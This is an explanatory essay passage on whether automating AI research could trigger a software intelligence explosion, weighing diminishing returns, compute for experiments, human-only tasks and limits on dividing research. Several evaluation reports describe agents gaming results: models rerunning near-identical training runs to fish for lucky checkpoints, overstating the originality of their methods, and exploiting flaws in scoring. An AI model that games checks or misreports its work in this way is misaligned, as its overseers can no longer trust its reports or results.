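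*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) presents a statistical method for this problem that works in fields where only an average rate of progress is available. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) applies the method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort.

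Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values above and below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort directly, from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the field tripled. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, puts r slightly below 1. Whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold therefore depends on whether research effort is measured by papers or by OpenAI's resources.

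Both measures leave out some relevant research. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language excludes that work. OpenAI's budget likewise excludes the academic research the company uses. If academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, total research effort has grown more slowly than these figures suggest, and the true r is higher.

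The growth of compute probably biases the estimates in the other direction. Companies acquired chips and researchers at the same time, so nobody can tell from the record what the researchers would have achieved without the chips. Some improvements also bring large gains only when developers train with a great deal of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains otherwise. With a fixed stock of chips, future researchers might therefore get less from each idea than past ones did. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute cuts their estimates to a third, which brings all the central values below 1.

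The estimates of r are also based on training efficiency, but the argument depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, and that depends on how efficiently it can run a finished model. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models. They add that most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, so the true value could be higher.

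Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might not hold after automation. Economists have tested the Jones equation on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. For now, the evidence suggests that r may be above 1, but not that this is much more likely than not.

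### Hard ceilings

Some improvements have a limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of the basic calculations in training or running a model. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its peak speed, no programmer, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. An AI system that is excellent at improving kernels could bring rapid progress, but this would end as the kernels approached the limit.

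Parts of a system that don't improve can also limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's example of a program that engineers can only partly speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of the work than others.

Low ceilings on efficiency are common in computing. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of algorithms over several decades. Nearly half had barely become more efficient at handling large amounts of data, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. The ceiling for AI software as a whole is unknown but could be very high. Davidson and Houlden assumed that efficiency could still rise by six to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, or 20 to 53 doublings.

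### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that AI may run out of discoveries long before the field does. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches, while the person can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h × e^(−p − a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

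Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and p and a are the person's and the robot's effort, each adjusted for how quickly that picker finds apples. Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples, and the person has already picked half of those at every height. However long the robot works, it can only reduce the apples left from 50 per cent to 30 per cent, because the rest are within the person's reach but not its own.

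In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, and then people must do the work until a more capable generation arrives. Extra copies of the same AI add little because they find the same things. One agent might be worth a week or a month of a professional's time, but two agents would not be worth twice as much.

Evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people invented a new training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21 per cent, while two of the changes made with AI's help saved about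 1 per cent each.

Cunningham and colleagues report that METR later tested how much more agents achieve in that contest when they have more money to spend. Human contributors estimated that their work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' first gains were cheaper, but the agents had almost stopped improving once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR based this result on a single run, so the exact spending level at which the gains level off is uncertain.

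The model also gives a reason to doubt that the estimates of r apply to machines, because they come from human researchers, who could reach the whole tree. If machines can reach only part of it, a company with a million of them may exhaust that part in weeks, even if r was well above 1 for people.

Even if ideas get harder to find, AI that improves AI could still lead to an explosion, because each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If each improvement enables a larger one, progress will keep accelerating without human help. If the next discoveries are beyond the AI's ability, progress will stall. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that newer models could do mathematics far beyond their predecessors' abilities, so the plateau of one generation is a poor guide to the next. However, the proofs do not show how many discoveries about AI there are at each level of difficulty.

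### Effect on the timeline

Diminishing returns can delay the start of a takeoff. Until machines can do the research, companies have to keep adding people and chips to maintain the present pace, and if they cannot, automation will arrive later.

If r is below 1 once machines do all the research, automation still produces a burst of progress, but the burst fades. Progress could remain faster than today's for years without turning into an explosion, unless something else, such as a growing supply of chips, kept the burst going.

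If r is above 1, diminishing returns only slow the explosion. In the earlier worked case, with r at 1.5, a thousandfold gain in efficiency took 23 months. The same gain would take about 12 months if ideas did not get harder to find at all, so diminishing returns delay it by less than a year.

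## Experiments need computing power

Even with plenty of good ideas, researchers can't reliably predict whether a new way of training a model will help, so they train a model with it and compare the results. These experiments need chips, and a company that automates its research adds researchers without adding chips.

Models of takeoff often leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, but acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress.

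### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The total is partly a projection, because it comes from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

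Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in the stock market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 12 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

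If a thousand human researchers divided OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion equally, each would have $4.5 million a year for experiments. A million automated researchers would have $4,500 each, enough to rent one leading AI chip for three months at about $2 an hour. The automated researchers would also need chips to run on. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main limit on how much automation could speed up progress was how long experiments take to run.

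Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them useful, but not that nothing could replace them. A company with a million researchers thinking about which experiments to run might need far fewer experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another, in this case how easily thinking can replace experiments. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. If σ is zero, compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

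The usual formula assumes that σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

- **F** is research effort, which takes the place of L in the Jones equation.
- **K** is the compute available for experiments.
- **L** is research labour, human or automated.
- **γ** (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

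Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and K, L and F all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 2L/(L + 1). Ten times as many researchers produce 1.8 times the research effort, and no number of researchers can more than double it. If σ is 2, the formula reduces to (0.5 + 0.5√L)², which grows without limit as L increases.

The last row of the table shows how this changes the earlier example, in which λ was 0.6, β was 0.4 and each doubling of efficiency took 13 per cent less time than the one before.

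| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with 10 times the researchers | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Effort with 100 times the researchers | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Effort with a million times the researchers | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Each doubling of efficiency, in the long run | 32% longer than the last | 7% longer | 13% shorter |

If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r is above 1. If σ is 1, r × (1 − γ) must be above 1. When γ, the weight of compute, is two-thirds, r must be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute cut their estimates to a third. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

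### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute was probably a good substitute for people.

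On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. They then repeated the analysis, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

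The two estimates rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, cheaper chips let them run more experiments every year. If an experiment must be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest run, it needs more computing power as that run grows. Better software does not help in that case, because it improves both in the same proportion.

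Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the estimates. They have better data for the first, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second depends on a very rough figure. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

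The dataset also has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Improvements that need scale

The history of AI software also suggests that compute matters. An earlier study had estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. Even including improvements that other researchers had measured, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

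They found much of the missing progress when they compared designs at different sizes. Before the transformer, developers often used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory) for language. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest standard, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

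Another gain came from a 2022 discovery about how to divide computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. The discovery also mattered more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. But their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also did not study newer methods such as training models to reason at length.

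If they are right, part of what forecasters measure as progress in software is really growth in compute. Suppose developers invent nothing after the transformer but train a larger one each year. Their models will seem to become more efficient every year compared with an LSTM of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, even though their methods are the same as the year before. This kind of progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

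A shortage of compute would also make discoveries harder. A method that works very well in a huge training run may look no better than existing methods in a small one, or even worse, so researchers with few chips might discard it. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and confirm.

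Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scale, but suggest this is because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would make good use of them. Researchers who knew they would never get more chips might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as many academics already do. The historical record cannot show how well they would succeed, since the compute of leading companies has grown throughout.

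### Ways around a shortage of compute

Tom Davidson argued against a binding limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Sceptics had taken a σ of about 0.7 from studies of American factories. If labour and computing power are weighted equally, that value would cap research at about six times its present speed. Davidson replied that such studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas automation could change it many thousandfold. Studies of longer periods find higher values, perhaps because firms have time to reorganize around the more abundant input. The factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones.

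Researchers with more time to think could save compute by extrapolating from small experiments to large ones, designing each experiment to answer more questions, checking the code before a run, and stopping a run as soon as it was clearly failing. The savings would depend on how well machines can choose experiments.

Davidson also pointed out that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and an explosion again needs only an r above 1. This is a strong reply, but it requires the computing power needed per experiment to fall as fast as the computing power needed per researcher. If it falls more slowly and σ is below 1, experiments will eventually limit the rate of progress. The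 reply fails if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs.

Davidson doubted that software progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Those runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet software had not improved more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because growing compute may have kept the measured rate of software progress steady while real discoveries became rarer.

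*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with as much compute as a normal AI company but a fifth of the staff, all working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should, by the same reasoning, expect a company with a vast number of very fast researchers to make much more. But losing researchers can slow research by a larger factor than adding them speeds it up. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would lose 82 per cent of its research effort, while one with a million times as many would only double it.

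Davidson concluded that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research could become at most 32 times as fast as today, and having a thousand times as many researchers would make it about ten times as fast. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone would multiply the effective compute used in training by 100,000 within a year, despite any shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues assume in their fast takeoff that compute does not become a bottleneck, but they call the evidence on this mixed.

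### How to test the limit

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets to test directly how much compute limits progress. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would be less of a bottleneck than sceptics think. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in progressively larger ones, which would test the assumption on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. A third set of experiments would distinguish gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better training data.

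Testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so few organizations could do it. Ho and Whitfill therefore doubt that experiments will resolve the whole question. They suggest also checking whether past improvements came mainly from companies with the most compute or from the same few people.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labour and compute. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

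A survey asking managers about doubling their researchers would probably not reveal much. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. With a hundred times the researchers, effort rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and thirtyfold if it is 2. AI agents would make a test on that scale affordable, but the result would be informative only if the agents were good enough researchers.

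### Effect on the timeline

A shortage of compute for experiments mainly slows the rise after machines can do AI research. How much depends on the ceiling on how far automation can speed up research. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months at today's pace, β is 0.4, and a company gets no new chips. If automation immediately doubled the pace of research but could never raise it further, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take nearly 18 years. With a ceiling of six times today's pace, it would take about six years. With a ceiling of 32 times, it would take about 13 months, the only one of these cases close to a fast takeoff.

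Companies will probably keep buying chips, but if compute limits their experiments, research effort can grow only as fast as compute does. With r at 1.5, efficiency would double one and a half times each time compute doubled. A company that doubled its compute every year would double its efficiency every eight months, which is barely faster than today. After an initial burst, takeoff could go only as fast as the world could build chips, and it would slow further if money or electricity for them ran short.

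## Research that machines cannot yet do or check

Human researchers, like chips, are an input that a company cannot multiply at will. If machines cannot do some part of AI research, people have to do it, and the rest of the work may have to wait for them.

### The last tenth of the work

The limit in Thorstad's example of a program also applies to research. If machines do 90 hours of a 100-hour project instantly, people still need ten hours for the rest, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of the work left to people, so it is 20 times if that share is 5 per cent and 100 times if it is 1 per cent. The last tasks therefore matter most. Going from 98 to 99 per cent automated doubles the project's maximum speed, which is as much as automating the whole first half does.

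This arithmetic assumes that nothing can make up for the missing human work. In practice, if people are slow to pick the most promising of five ideas, a company might have machines test all five. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, allows for this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the company moves all its people to the tasks that machines cannot do. If h is the share of those tasks, research can go at most this many times faster than it would without AI:

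(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If h is 10 per cent, the limit is 10 when σ is 0, 100 when σ is 0.5, and about 370 when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli considers most plausible. That tenth of the work could therefore be a severe or a minor obstacle, depending on σ.

### Two conditions for an explosion

The simplest models of takeoff treat quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. With a fixed number of chips and people, an explosion requires both of these to be above 1:

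- **Efficiency returns**, λη/β, are how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when total research effort doubles. Here η (eta) is the percentage rise in AI work per chip when AI technology improves by 1 per cent.
- **Capability returns**, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. Here μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the human-only share when AI technology improves by 1 per cent.

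If the efficiency returns are high enough but the capability returns are not, the AI workforce grows but is eventually held up by work that only people can do. In the opposite case, machines take over more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli estimated how fast the human-only share is shrinking by combining METR's time horizons with the length of the tasks in METR's tests. He calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, he estimated capability returns of 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

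On these estimates, the human-only share could shrink less than a third as fast as Tadepalli thinks without preventing an explosion. But he assumes that a task's length determines whether a machine can do it, and METR's tests include only tasks that a computer can score. Deciding whether to abandon a failing project may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for a machine than a week of programming. If research contains many such decisions, people will remain necessary for longer than the horizons imply. The human-only share also never reaches zero in the model, so the model cannot describe what would happen after full automation.

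### Work that a computer can check

Some AI research is easy to check. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result anyone had claimed was 2,600. A program counts the steps, so an agent can try one change after another and keep whatever works. Developers can also train models by rewarding them for good scores on such tasks.

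No program can determine whether a question is worth asking, whether the evidence supports a conclusion, or whether it is time to start again. Even experts often disagree about these things. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, choosing pairs where experienced researchers agreed on which proposal was better. The company still estimates that other researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

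Models have improved faster at work that can be clearly scored, so the objection is strongest for research that requires judgement. Three tests from 2026 measured how well models choose experiments, invent methods and carry out whole projects.

### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second AI system writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The first model keeps proposing experiments in this way until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts direct the same coding system, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

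The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could match their results with less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This weakens the objection that experiments need too much compute, since a researcher who chooses experiments better needs less chip time.

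The models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months relative to the experts' scores, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching results that people could also reach was improving much faster than their ability to surpass those results.

The tasks also came with a score that models could check after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Taken at face value, the drop would set models back by one doubling, or three months of progress at the recent pace. A larger gap could remain because the researchers still chose the problem, and *TasteVal* does not test whether a model can find one worth solving.

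### Inventing methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the improvement with that of SDPO, a recently published training technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

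GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, a practice described in Fable 5's log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports overstated how useful and original the methods were. The test had a clear numerical score, but people still had to read the logs to interpret it.

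Two newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy, while Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on reproducing SDPO after several poor results. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea too. One technique is a small sample, but other studies also find few inventions. Of 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), 111 combined established techniques and only three were new. Another 16 exploited flaws in the scoring. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) found that agents sometimes matched or beat the best human method, but mostly recombined choices people had already made.

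In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no invented component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, most of which also combined existing methods. A lack of invention would hold back machines only to the extent that AI progress depends on invention. Clark thinks most AI progress does not, whereas Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model implies that machines without new ideas will run out of improvements.

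### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to the work of an independent researcher. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it has seen before. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers on the conference's six-point scale.

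They gave one paper 2 points and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents also began with ideas close to the authors' own.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them too early, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half their money unspent.

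The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train AI systems to do better research, and machines could check work that now needs human judgement. The experiment doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

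Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. The researchers also do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, machines could fail every test of this kind and still speed up AI progress enormously.

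### Narrow and broad ability

That possibility could lead to a takeoff in which AI improves quickly at optimising AI but slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad ability, which is skill at other valuable work. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability feeds back into better algorithms. They estimate that the feedback was still too weak in 2026 to sustain an acceleration.

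Whether broad ability keeps up with efficiency depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to it. In the earlier case with r at 1.5, efficiency doubles ten times in 23 months. If each doubling added only half as much broad ability as the one before, all ten would add less than twice as much as the first. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is plausible, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and other work may lack the necessary data.

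They expect the same unevenness to cause temporary growth spurts in AI research itself. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

Today's models do some tasks much better than others. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65 per cent. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos.

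### Patel and Wu on choosing the measure

Patel nevertheless expects narrow progress to lead to broad progress. He argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that machines will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because AI has advanced so quickly in fields where computers can check the results. Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it. In her view, turning vague goals into measures that a machine cannot game is "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

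Patel replied later in November that AI research already has many good measures. The main one is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many fields.

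Machines can try to reduce loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show it falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the preceding years. But OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, so the figures are weak evidence of a model's grasp of law or medicine. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and act as useful, honest assistants. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for the first stage of training, and Wu's for the second. Patel's examples show that a good algorithm can spread far beyond its original use, but a transformer could generate images only after somebody had trained it on images.

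### Whether machines can make their own data

Data may therefore limit progress even if machines become excellent at designing algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most apparent algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. If he is right, a company could have a million automated researchers and still lack the data they need to improve its models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this claim for the first stage of training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text, then gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs were tiny compared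 with those of leading companies, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements in model design bring large gains only at scale. The study may therefore understate what better designs contribute.

Patel does not think this makes data a bottleneck. Most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and producing artificial text, which machine-learning researchers do without expert knowledge of other fields. A machine that could replace those researchers could do this work too. As another reason for doubt, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others concluded that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have.

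Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, consisting of tasks for the model to attempt and a way to recognise success in each. For programs and proofs, machines can generate new tasks and check the answers. For other work, data companies hire experts. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a specialist in company buyouts who designs a simulated workplace, with documents and spreadsheets, and sets the standards for good work. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

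AI has begun to speed up this work too. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, expects stronger models to increase the supply of training tasks and data, though people still help direct the work and decide which results to keep. An expert who used to write one task a week might write 20 with AI's help, but she would still have to know what a good buyout looks like. Her knowledge would be unnecessary only if machines could learn the same thing from existing records or from the results of real deals, which may take years to arrive.

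### Effect on the timeline

If people remain essential to part of AI research, takeoff starts later. Companies' research may become much faster before then, but its pace will level off at what the remaining human work allows. The delay depends on how quickly machines take over that work. At the rate Tadepalli estimates, the human-only share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in about 11 months, or about two years without growth in compute. Tasks that need judgement could take much longer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November study of Anthropic found no bottleneck so far, but Anthropic's people were still directing the research.

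If the objection is right, an early explosion could also be limited to certain fields. Machines might far surpass people at programming, mathematics and optimising AI within a year, while their ability to run a company or treat patients improved at roughly today's pace. Their abilities in business and medicine would catch up only when people or machines found reliable ways to measure success there.

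## Research steps that cannot be hurried

Even if machines could do every part of AI research, the research would still take time. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and a company cannot use a new model until its training is finished. Two papers from the summer of 2026 argue that the usual models of takeoff leave out these delays.

### Dividing research among more workers

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can't be scaled up by duplicating work, as manufacturing can. A furniture maker with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many chairs by doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them, because two copies of an algorithm are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide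 the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

Some research steps cannot begin until earlier ones are finished. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines engineers trying to double the efficiency of a robot factory. However many engineers join the project, they will not finish in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Training a model likewise involves a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones. A company could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. A model with ten trillion weights, each of them only 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of ten trillion versions, and a store that held them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

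Researchers also have to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they have different plans worth pursuing and can learn from one another's results. Copies of one AI model tend to share biases, however clever they are. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through the exponent λ. But in the equation, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, whether it goes from ten researchers to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion, so a large enough workforce can reach any speed. If λ were 0.6 and the robot factory's engineers normally took four years to double its efficiency, about 740 million times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes.

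*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) fixes λ at 0.75 but mentions a way to let it vary. A growing population of AI researchers might take on the easily divided tasks first, so that each further increase in numbers would help less.

Trammell proposes a stricter limit. He adds another input to research, "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or machines divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once would be an example, as is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model, the scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelization technology, limits research. Beyond a certain number, more researchers would add nothing, although better technology can raise that number. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input, so the historical record may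 show little sign of this limit.

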